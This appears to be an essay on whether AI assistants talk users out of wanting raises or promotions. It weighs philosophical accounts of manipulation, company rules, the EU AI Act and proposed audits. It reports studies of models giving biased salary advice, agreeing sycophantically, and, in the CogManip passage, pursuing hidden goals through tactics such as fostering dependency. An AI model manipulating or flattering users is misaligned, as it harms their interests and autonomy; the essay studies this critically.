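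The researchers compared the salaries suggested for men and women, for four ethnic groups, and for expatriates, migrants and refugees. The suggestions differed significantly in 111 of the 400 comparisons (27.8 per cent), while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Refugees mostly got lower figures and expatriates higher ones. Women got substantially lower figures than men in some jobs, but the gender gap was significant in four of the ten jobs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and in only one for GPT-4o Mini.

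The researchers then combined the descriptions with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 cases, the models suggested significantly higher figures to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee". The comparison was deliberately extreme, and few people would put all of those details into one question, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have them.

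These results show bias, not self-interest. The models gained nothing when a refugee asked for less, and they probably learned the pattern from their training text. They didn't change what anyone wanted either, since a woman who follows the advice may want as much money as before but ask for less. Still, the harm is similar, and it is hard to notice because she never sees the figure a man would have got. In another of the team's experiments, models checked users' answers to test questions. Wherever they treated men and women significantly differently, they were more likely to tell a woman that she was right, even when she was wrong. A woman could therefore find an assistant more agreeable than a man would, even though its advice costs her money. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

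### One and a half million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask of Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used two versions of Claude to screen 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rate how far each could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation had severe potential to distort value judgements if, for example, the user systematically left moral questions to the AI.

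Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The team also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written, and found some for beliefs and actions. They found none for value judgements, but a user who didn't notice her values shifting would have shown no such signs.

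Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether people ended up demanding less, and their definition of disempowerment might miss such a change. They hold that a person can be empowered in almost any situation, even in prison, if she sees it accurately, judges it by her own values and acts on them, a view Epictetus would have shared. By this standard, a worker whom an assistant has talked out of asking for a raise is disempowered only if she has lost touch with the facts or her own values, and we could not tell from her new calm whether she had.

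### Assistants that take the user's side

Many of the conversations in that study went in the opposite direction. In one group, Claude told people that their partners were toxic or manipulative, that they deserved better and that they must leave. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. An assistant that learned from these ratings might well tell the warehouse worker that her manager is exploiting her.

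Studies of emotional support also find that AI often agrees with people. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues had six models reply to people who had asked for support on Reddit. Depending on the model, 89 to 96 per cent of replies validated the person's feelings, for example by telling her she wasn't overreacting, and 55 to 99 per cent gave advice.

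But advice doesn't always encourage someone to ask for more. The study's examples of advice include both "Definitely talk to your boss" and "get some ice cream!", and only the first would bring the worker closer to a raise. The first three models also asked questions in only 1 to 11 per cent of their replies. Epicurus would have wanted to know whether she needed the promotion for the rent or for the status, but a model that doesn't ask may comfort her equally in both cases.

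Reframing seems to be less common than validation. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) fed Reddit posts to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, piece by piece, as a person might reveal a problem in a chat. Llama gave advice in 58.9 per cent of its replies and validation in 55.7 per cent. The category closest to reframing, "situational appraisal", appeared in 21.4 per cent of Llama's replies and 2.0 per cent of OLMo's. These figures probably overstate how often the models told people to see a problem differently, because the category also included other kinds of reply. For example, it included a reply that asked a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant how the couple would manage school and work.

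Star and colleagues also found that both models explained less when they appeared to register more distress. In Llama's replies, teaching fell from 35.8 per cent at the lowest level of distress to 8.3 per cent at the highest. OLMo also gave less advice. If larger assistants behave the same way, the worker might get the least practical help on the day she is angriest about her pay. She would then be no closer to a raise, even though nobody had talked her out of it.

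People tend to like what assistants tell them. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies to Reddit users struggling with self-discipline. These raters ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But they judged the text of the advice, not what happened to anyone who followed it.

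Whether an assistant raises or lowers people's demands may depend on how its developer scores it and who pays for what people want. Suppose an assistant agrees with the worker so warmly that she also wants an apology and a better manager. Her fraction falls from 6/10 to 6/12, but she gives the chat a thumbs-up, and the assistant's developer doesn't have to pay for her raise, whereas the employer who provides the wellbeing app does.

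## When the same advice becomes manipulation

If the warehouse worker stops asking for a raise, the employer who pays for the wellbeing app saves money and her old friend doesn't. This is a reason to suspect the employer, but it doesn't show that he has manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and he counts as a manipulator under some of their definitions but not others.

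Suppose the friend, the app and the AI assistant all tell her, in the same words, to want only what depends on her. The friend has watched her lose sleep over the promotion and believes the advice is good. The employer tested two sets of messages for the app and kept the one that was followed by fewer requests for raises. Replies like the assistant's became more frequent in training because they scored well, without anyone choosing the words.

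### Four accounts and their counterexamples

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest examples are imaginary, such as a subliminal advert that makes someone want a drink without any thought. Everyday manipulators usually need their victims to think, even if they think about the wrong things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers another definition more promising. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the person couldn't easily become aware of. Writers on AI often say something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulators often obscure their intentions.

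The usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation has to stay hidden is a guilt trip. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous, and he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Klenk also objects that if the claim were true, whether a car salesman manipulates a buyer by playing on the buyer's pride would depend on how alert the buyer is.

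Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a form of trickery. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move one of these levers away from the setting he thinks is right for the other person. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards by analogy with lying, since someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true.

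It follows that the employer doesn't manipulate the worker if he sincerely thinks she would be better off not wanting the promotion. Noggle accepts the same conclusion about a sincere advertiser, and even about a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, though he says we can condemn them on other grounds. But people easily believe what is in their interest to believe, so many employers won't count as manipulative on this account.

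The view that manipulation means trying to make someone believe something false or feel something inappropriate also has trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a man who cooks badly and tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat her lunch. He seems to be manipulating her, but it isn't obvious that he wants her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate.

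Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had such cases in mind when they placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. But pressure doesn't explain every case either. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello without pressure, by leaving a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Noggle has since tried to unite the two kinds by arguing that both work through mistakes, and that a person who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement. But the cook's wife may give in because she judges, correctly, that a bad lunch is the lesser evil.

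On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals any reasons she may have for it. Klenk applies this to the meditation app Headspace. Its reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them only to keep people using the app, but not if they chose them because the reminders show people reasons to be mindful. By this test the employer manipulates his staff, since he kept whichever messages reduced requests for raises, regardless of whether they showed staff any reason to want less.

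Critics can object that this covers too much. Klenk grants that a lot of buying and selling, and much of what parents do with small children, would count as manipulation, but replies that manipulation needn't be wrong. Yet a friend who hugs the worker after bad news probably isn't wondering whether a hug reveals reasons, and it is odd to call the hug manipulation, even harmless manipulation.

The table applies the four accounts to the three advisers.

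| Manipulation is... | The friend | The employer, through the app | The AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, the worker can see what she is doing and why | Yes, if the worker can't easily find out why he chose the messages | Yes, if she can't easily find out what training rewarded |
| Trickery | No, she believes the advice | Only if he thinks it is wrong for the worker | Only if it has a view of what is right for her and steers her away from it |
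| Pressure | No, unless she would sulk | Yes, if the worker fears that her manager checks who reads the messages | No, unless it nags |
| Indifference to reasons | No, she wants the worker to see the point | Yes | Yes, if the score alone selected its replies |

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes harder cases in which the manipulator uses only good reasons. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, I spend that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. You reasoned well throughout, but if you later read my diary, you could reasonably say that I had been manipulating you. The app could do the same by giving the worker months of accurate advice about sleep and back pain so that she trusts what it says about pay later.

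Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit all of these cases. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need one. We can instead identify the feature of an influence that made us suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem.

### Truth, disclosure, consent and dependence

The most obvious thing to check is whether the adviser tells the truth, especially about the odds. Under the formula for keeping or dropping a desire, a false figure can make the worker give up something worth wanting, but so can a true one. Suppose 40 people have applied to be shift lead and 12 got the job. Her manager can truthfully say that 30 per cent of applicants succeed. With the same values as before (10 for the job and 5 for frustration), the desire is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, and she drops it. But suppose 16 of the 40 had two years' experience, as she does, and 8 of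 those succeeded. Her own chance is then nearer 50 per cent, and the desire is worth 2.5.

The manager has said nothing false, but he has misled her if he knew about the second figure. A friend who misremembers the numbers gives her bad advice without manipulating her. Checking whether advice is true is a good test for manipulation only if we also consider what the adviser left out and whether any error was an honest mistake.

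A disclosure test identifies some manipulation that a truth test misses. By Colburn's test, the app's messages are covert if they would stop working once the worker knew why her employer pays for them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly makes an undisclosed objective central to manipulation, one that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Asking whether an influence *could* survive disclosure also avoids Klenk's objection about alert victims, because the answer is the same whether or not the worker finds out.

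Still, some influence is vicious even though it works when disclosed. In another of Gorin's cases, which Klenk retells, two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he is open about why. She relapses and loses the promotion. Some kindnesses, by contrast, would fail the disclosure test. A friend who takes the worker to the cinema to keep her mind off the announcement may succeed only if he doesn't tell her the reason.

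It also matters whether the worker asked for the change. If she goes to a Stoic teacher because she wants to care less about promotion, he is helping her make a change she chose. But friends often give good advice that nobody asked for. And someone who asks for a result hasn't agreed to every way of producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision may be justified, but another way would have been better.

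*The Hidden Puppet Master* counts reversibility among the things that affect how bad an influence is, along with the user's vulnerability and any imbalance of power. The worker may change her mind too late to undo the consequences, for example if she wants the promotion again in March but applications closed in February. She may also never reconsider, because someone who has stopped wanting a job has little reason to wonder whether she should want it. A careful adviser could suggest that she apply first and work on not minding afterwards.

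Finally, advice might make her more or less dependent on the adviser. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) include dependency among 15 manipulative tactics, defining it as deliberately drawing out an interaction or hinting that the user can rely only on the AI. They gave each of 13 language models a hidden goal and a list of a simulated user's weak points, then had the models hold 13,000 short conversations with that user. The higher the models scored on dependency, the less the simulated user held on to its own judgement (a correlation of −0.73).

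These figures are weak evidence about people, because the "user" was another language model, told to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the AI hit a weakness. The AI judge was told not to give a zero lightly, so its manipulation scores are probably too high. The list of tactics is more useful. Another tactic on it is to blame a problem in the outside world on the user's sensitivity, selfishness or lack of professionalism. An app would be doing this if it told the worker that two days' notice bothers her only because she is inflexible.

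Dependence isn't always a sign of manipulation, though. Someone with a chronic illness relies on her doctor for good reason, and Epicurean pupils relied on friends to notice their faults. And some manipulators don't want their victims to come back. A shop's assistant might talk a customer into accepting a small voucher for a broken kettle so that she doesn't contact the shop again.

### A selfish employer and a kind liar

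Suppose the employer gives up the app and accurately quotes the opening of Epictetus's *Handbook* at a staff meeting, hoping that people will ask for less. Suppose also that the worker's friend, who can't bear to see her disappointed again, tells her that her chance of promotion is one in five, though the friend knows it is one in two.

The friend has manipulated the worker by giving her a false belief where a true one mattered. The friend meant well, but that is a weaker excuse for her than for the father who lied to get his children out of the burning house, because the worker is an adult who can weigh a fifty-fifty chance. The friend could also have been honest and said that she hated watching the worker go through this again.

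The employer is harder to judge. His motives don't weaken the argument in *The Handbook*, and the worker can check for herself whether her manager's decisions are up to her. A person can have a selfish reason for speaking and still choose his words because they inform. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer needn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past to avoid manipulating them.

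But perhaps the employer doesn't care whether Epictetus informs anyone, and would have used a bad argument just as readily. Klenk would then call him a manipulator, and Gorin's case of the planned lie supports that conclusion. The philosopher Massimo Renzo would probably disagree. He holds that manipulators try to make people respond badly to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. If the employer wants a sound argument to persuade his staff, he isn't trying to make them do either.

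The disagreement shrinks if we separate manipulative acts from manipulated behaviour, as Klenk recommends. The employer may be acting manipulatively, because he treats his staff's reasoning as a convenient way to cut his wage bill. A worker who thinks the argument over and accepts it on its merits may still be making no mistake. She can complain about his attitude, but she has no reason to abandon her conclusion.

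So a selfish motive doesn't make sound advice wrong, but it does affect which sound advice people hear. The employer is unlikely to also tell the story of Helvidius Priscus, the senator who refused to be silenced.

### What a conflict of interest proves

An adviser has a conflict of interest when a possible gain could sway a judgement that somebody else relies on. The conflict is a situation rather than an act, so it can't by itself wrong anybody. For example, a dentist earns money from a filling she recommends, but the patient may still need it.

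A conflict of interest does reduce what the worker can learn from the bare fact that someone recommends a course of action. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely that giving up on the promotion would be good or bad for her. Her friend would recommend giving up in 80 per cent of cases where it was good for her and 20 per cent of cases where it was bad. If the friend recommends it, the probability that it is good for her rises from 0.5 to

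(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The employer would recommend giving up in every case, so his recommendation leaves the probability at 0.5. She can still learn from any of his reasons that she can check. If he unexpectedly advised her to apply, even though he would have to give her a raise, she should take that seriously.

People can also be too quick to suspect manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the writer Sarah Skwire, who complains that two economists infer manipulation too readily from choices that seem irrational to them. She accuses them of contempt for people poorer than themselves. If the worker hears Epictetus from her employer and decides that Epictetus is right, outsiders shouldn't assume that she has been fooled, because she may simply like her present job.

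### The adviser who controls the obstacle

Now suppose the manager who sets the shifts tells the worker that she will never get more than two days' notice, so she would be happier not wanting more. Her friend would be making a prediction if he said this, but the manager is presenting his own decision as a prediction. He sets the probability used in the formula for keeping or dropping a desire.

Gorin describes a doctor in a similar position. His patient is ninety, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. The doctor has already decided not to provide it, partly because a younger or healthier patient would benefit more, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 per cent don't, and she decides against it. Gorin points out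 that she didn't really refuse the treatment, because it was never on offer.

The doctor isn't malicious, and both of his figures are true. But because his patient thinks she made the decision, she doesn't argue or ask to see somebody else. Similarly, a manager who has already chosen another candidate for shift lead could keep telling the worker about the phone calls shift leads get on Sundays until she withdraws. He would never have to turn her down, so she would have no refusal to appeal.

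G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) offers a test that helps when the person giving the advice is completely open. An argument passes this "interpersonal test" only if it justifies a policy no matter who presents it to whom. Cohen discussed the 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax by the British finance minister, Nigel Lawson. Defenders of the cut said that high earners would work less hard without it. Cohen replied that when high earners use this argument themselves, they are the ones who make it true. He compared them to a kidnapper. As Crooked Timber's *Justice for we but not for me* (2009) explains, it may be prudent to pay a ransom, but the kidnapper can't use that to justify his demand.

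When the manager says "You won't get more notice, so learn not to want it," his argument fails Cohen's test, because the worker can reply that he could give her more notice. But he isn't manipulating her if he openly tells her that he could change the shifts, has decided not to, and thinks she would be happier if she stopped minding, because he hasn't hidden anything or tricked her. He may still be wronging her if she has a claim to proper notice.

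With an adviser like this, asking why he leaves the obstacle in place is more useful than asking whether he is manipulating her. Sometimes he has a good reason. If two excellent candidates want one post, he has to disappoint one of them, and he can decently help that person take it well. If orders arrive only the day before, giving her longer notice might be very expensive, and he can show her the figures and let her dispute them. If he has no good reason, he is offering her contentment in place of something he could and perhaps should give her.

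A manager could also discourage an applicant without giving any advice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberately making something harder than it needs to be so that people won't choose it. A manager who demands six forms from every applicant makes applying harder without needing to change anyone's beliefs. Advice to give up may then be accurate, because the process really is miserable.

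In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained, in the relevant sense, by an injustice. If the forms are unjust, the worker who gives up because of them could count as manipulated, whatever anyone said to her. The proposal depends heavily on what "the relevant sense" means, because someone who buys a new bicycle after hers is stolen also acts because of an injustice, but nobody would say the thief manipulated her into buying it.

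### Manipulation that nobody intended

The AI assistant may have no intentions towards the worker. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour even if their designers didn't intend it. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. If training has only made soothing replies more frequent, it is hard to say who acted deliberately.

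A definition of manipulation that leaves out intention and looks only at the effect on the victim would count too much as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of a man called Daniel. Another person sets off a sudden desire in him to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, yet that person hasn't manipulated him.

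In Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk argues that an influence can be non-accidental because of its function, even if nobody intends it. This suggests a way to distinguish the two cases. Daniel's longing was presumably an accident, but the assistant's soothing replies are non-accidental because they became frequent through their effect on people like the worker. If training rewarded that effect whether or not the replies showed anyone a reason, they also fit Klenk's description of an influence that is indifferent to reasons.

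This is a good account of the difference, but it may count too much as manipulation. A proverb such as "money can't buy happiness" may survive partly because it comforts people who have no money, whether or not it gives them a reason to be content, but it would be strange to call this manipulation.

Klenk has also doubted whether machines can aim to reveal reasons, since he wrote that most of them couldn't even grasp cause and effect. That objection is now out of date, because assistants explain causes and set out the reasons for and against a choice. Some also plan how to influence people, at least when instructed to. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, each model wrote down how it would pursue its hidden goal before it replied. If an assistant works out that the worker will rate it more highly once she stops wanting the promotion, and chooses its words accordingly, it is doing much of what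 a human manipulator does. It matters more to her whether the assistant has left out the odds than whether it has intentions in the full human sense.

Intent may matter more for deciding whom to blame. A developer that carelessly rewards contentment may be responsible for the result without having wanted it. But if it learns that users are giving up things they would have wanted to keep, and leaves the score unchanged because the score looks good, the developer can no longer call the result an accident.

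## Rules and checks for an AI that gives such advice

If a developer finds that its assistant talks people out of things they would have wanted to keep, it can change how it scores the assistant. It can also write rules for what the assistant may say, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A useful test for any such rule is how it applies to advice that is true and open but self-serving. For example, the employer who quotes Epictetus accurately to his staff might now do it through an app, with a notice that he pays for the app and saves money when they ask for less.

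### What the companies ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which Anthropic published and uses to train Claude, defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may offer evidence and arguments, and may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling her how it is trying to influence her, or if it expects her to be upset if she found out.

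The employer's open advice seems to pass. The manager would fail by truthfully telling the warehouse worker that 30 per cent of applicants succeed while knowing that people with her experience do much better. Askell and Carlsmith forbid Claude to create false impressions, even with technically true statements or selective emphasis.

The rules are more lenient about who is behind the advice. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it discusses without giving a reason, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have one. An employer could therefore tell a Claude-based wellbeing app to talk about stress and never about pay. Claude should still tell the worker that it can't help with pay, so that she can ask elsewhere, and the employer may not use Claude against her basic interests. But it is hard to say whether an app that praises contentment every morning and won't discuss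 pay is only limited or is working against her. Claude may also not know that the employer kept the messages that reduced requests for raises.

The warning sign also has a weakness, because Claude can use it only if it notices that it is trying to influence someone. If training has only made soothing replies more common, Claude may find nothing to be uncomfortable about. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing and not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping them. But they also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off", and a worker who has just given up four unmet wants probably feels that way.

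OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out things the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

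So an assistant may openly suggest that the worker could be happier without the promotion, but it may not reach that conclusion by itself and quietly steer her towards it. OpenAI's examples could support opposite responses. On reflection, a person might regret an angry email, or might realise that a harder choice serves her deeper commitments better. Both could be true of a worker writing a furious message to her manager at midnight. An assistant that calms her down and then helps her write a better message has served her well, but if it only calms her down, her manager never hears from her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

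OpenAI also promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version leaves these red lines unchanged. An app that sends contentment messages to thousands of workers operates on a large scale, but whether allowing it would break the promise depends on what counts as manipulation. On some accounts, the open version of the app isn't manipulative.

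### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers both selling and using such a system, so it could apply to the employer as well as the company that made the app.

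The Act would almost certainly not prohibit the open advice, because a worker who knows the facts, and knows who profits, can make an informed decision. The misleading 30 per cent figure is more likely to be prohibited, since it could count as deceptive and might be the reason she doesn't apply. But a court might not consider the loss of an even chance of another 100 euros a month significant. The Act also counts harm to groups, which could matter if the same figure discouraged hundreds of people from applying.

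It is less clear whether the ban applies to influence that nobody planned. The ban covers techniques with a distorting effect as well as those with a distorting aim, and according to the Act's preamble, the harm need not be intended. A developer could still argue that a technique isn't "purposefully" manipulative if training made it common by accident.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) quotes lawmakers' narrower 2021 draft, which addressed subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. That draft would not have covered the manager's statistic, because a percentage is not subliminal.

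### A limit on how far advice may move someone

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the influence itself, whatever words the system uses. They compare what a person would come to want if the AI followed a certain way of behaving, π, with what she would come to want under a baseline, π₀, such as having no assistant. If *θ*ₜ stands for her preferences at time *t*, the distance between the two is

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[*θ*ₜ | π], E[*θ*ₜ | π₀] )

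where E means the average over the ways things might go and *d* is some measure of distance. The AI's behaviour is acceptable only if

Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*ₘₐₓ at every time *t*, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*.

They intend *δ*ₘₐₓ to limit how fast her preferences shift and *B* to limit the total shift.

Suppose the worker's desire for the promotion is 8 on a scale of 10 and would stay there without any advice. A good Stoic teacher lowers it by a point a week for four weeks, and it stays at 4. The employer's app lowers it by 2 points during the four weeks when applications are open. Then the messages stop and her desire returns to 8. In the table, *δ*ₘₐₓ is 3 and *B* is 30.

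| | Largest distance | Total over 12 weeks | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic teacher | 4 | 42 | No |
| Employer's app | 2 | 8 | Yes |

The teacher fails because the lesson lasted, and each week the worker stays calm adds another 4 to the total, even if she never speaks to the teacher again. The app passes even though she has missed the deadline. Tighter limits would make the app fail, but they would also stop the teacher sooner.

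*δ*ₘₐₓ caps how far she is from the baseline at each moment, not how fast she moves away from it, so it would allow a jump of 3 points overnight and forbid a drift of 4 points over a year.

Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose. For education, they suggest that the baseline could be a human tutor. If that tutor were a good Stoic, an AI that taught in the same way would score 0 and face no limit on how much it taught. The score would then depend almost entirely on who picks the baseline, and an employer might pick the contentment workshop he already runs. They also accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or violence. The programme that led village women in Andhra Pradesh to demand clean water would probably have broken a strict limit.

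Besides limiting influence, their proposal requires that a system not increase, on average, the factual errors on which a person's preferences rest. This would rule out telling the worker that her chance is one in five when it is one in two. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, which is a good reason to help her apply before the deadline, however she decides to feel about it.

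### Asking people how they want to change

A Stoic teacher the worker has chosen shouldn't have to stop after three points. Franklin and colleagues offer a way to allow for this with "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how one's preferences form. The worker might wish she cared less about promotion and be glad to get there by reading Epictetus, but not through messages her employer had tested on her colleagues.

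Drawing on Colburn, they accept learning and character planning as ways to change, but reject manipulation and induced addiction. They also extend the term "sludge" beyond bothersome forms to methods of changing behaviour that serve the person using them and not the person affected. This would count against the employer's app even if every message were true and the employer admitted its purpose. Neither company's rules nor Article 5 would clearly count against the app in that case.

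Kanwal and Tran build on this work, but they turn people's wishes about their own preferences into limits that a designer has to set. An assistant could instead ask the worker, when she signs up, whether she wants help getting things, help minding less when she can't get them, or both. It could also ask whether it may suggest the second kind of help when she has asked only for the first. Her answers would allow a teacher she chose to take her from 8 to 4, or to 0, but would not allow an app to change her when she never asked it to.

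Her answers wouldn't settle everything, though, because people's stated preferences can depend on how a question is worded, and the employer might be wording it here. A worker who ticks "help me feel calmer" in January hasn't agreed to stop caring about her pay. After a year of messages, she may also have come to like being changed by them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's own preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If the worker badly wants the job and occasionally wishes she were less ambitious, the assistant shouldn't treat that wish as permission to make her less ambitious.

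### Four checks

An assistant may not follow its rules, so somebody has to test how it behaves. The four checks below are proposals, and all their figures are invented.

A tester could give an assistant the same worker's problem twice, changing only who benefits if she gives up. In one version her employer provides the assistant, and in the other her union does. Both versions state the same odds of promotion, since a union might otherwise improve them. Suppose the assistant recommends acceptance in 60 per cent of 200 replies for the employer and 35 per cent of 200 for the union. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The tester would still have to read the replies, because the assistant may be declining to discuss pay in the employer's version and sending her elsewhere. An assistant that recommends acceptance to everybody would pass this check even if its advice were bad.

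Testers could also vary the status of the person asking. Researchers who did this found that models suggested lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates. In a test of advice about wanting less, a cleaner and a finance director would both complain about getting two days' notice of their hours, with the same chance of changing it. If the assistant drafts an email to the director's boss but gives the cleaner a breathing exercise, it is teaching contentment to the people who already have the least.

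Checking an assistant's odds is harder than it looks. A tester shouldn't judge them only by users who applied after hearing them, because those who hear "20 per cent" and apply anyway may be unusually strong candidates. It would be better to use old applications whose results the assistant hasn't seen. Kanwal and Tran mention the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If half of the applicants succeed, an assistant that always says 20 per cent has an average score of

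0.5 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.34

and one that always says 80 per cent also gets 0.34. The score shows that both are worse than an honest 50 per cent, which gets 0.25, but it can't tell discouragement from flattery. For that, the tester has to compare the average forecast with the success rate. The gloomy assistant is 30 points too low.

The slowest check is to survey people before they start using the assistant and again six months later. Both times, they would list what they want and what they think others owe them. The second time, they would also report whether they had applied for anything. A randomly chosen comparison group would go without the assistant, since people's wants change anyway. The researchers would then tell users how the developer had scored the assistant and who had paid for it, and ask whether they were still glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran also call for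 tests of long-term effects on what people value. But their formula for regret judges the whole period by the preferences a person has at the end, so it would miss a worker whose standards had shifted along with her wants. Keeping her first list would at least let her compare it with her second.

Outsiders could run the first three checks with little more than access to the assistant. The six-month study needs willing users and information that the developer or employer may not want to share.

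### A reply to the warehouse worker

Suppose the worker opens her employer's app late one evening. She writes that somebody else got the shift lead job, that she is sick of wanting it, and that she would like to stop. Another shift lead post is open until Friday. A good reply might be:

> I'm sorry. That's a horrible thing to find out from a noticeboard. I can help you care less about this job if you want to, and you can still apply for the one that closes on Friday. Eight of the last 16 applicants with two years' experience, like you, got the job. So your chance may be about even, though 16 people isn't a lot to go on. We could write the application tomorrow and then work on stopping it from keeping you awake. Your employer pays for this app and may save money if you stop asking for more. It would be worth talking to your union, or to someone who has done the job.

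The reply lets her make a serious attempt and still have some peace about the result, as a Stoic archer does. It gives the odds for people like her, with a note that they are rough. An assistant that didn't know the figures should say so and suggest whom to ask. The reply also discloses more than Askell and Carlsmith require, because they let a company withhold some information from users for business reasons, and an employer would probably like to leave out the sentence about saving money.

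The reply would have to change with the facts. If the company had abolished the post, the worker could not apply for it, and the assistant could spend more of the conversation on letting go or looking elsewhere. If her complaint were about missing wages, the assistant could still help her sleep, but it should tell her that the company owes her the money and help her ask for it.

### When she only wants comfort

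She might well hate this reply. She has had a miserable day, and the app has given her a sample size and a statement about its funding, when a friend would have comforted her.

Askell and Carlsmith describe a patient who wants to talk about a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. They want Claude to find out gently what the patient would like to know. They also let a user who only wants to vent ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if nothing indicates that the user is at risk. They consider needless caveats a fault.

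The assistant could therefore start with sympathy and ask whether she wants to think about the next job or just talk. If she just wants to talk, it can wait until morning to discuss the odds. It can also give the disclosure later, particularly if the app gave it when she signed up. But the application is due by Friday, so the assistant should mention the date once, even if she would rather not hear it.

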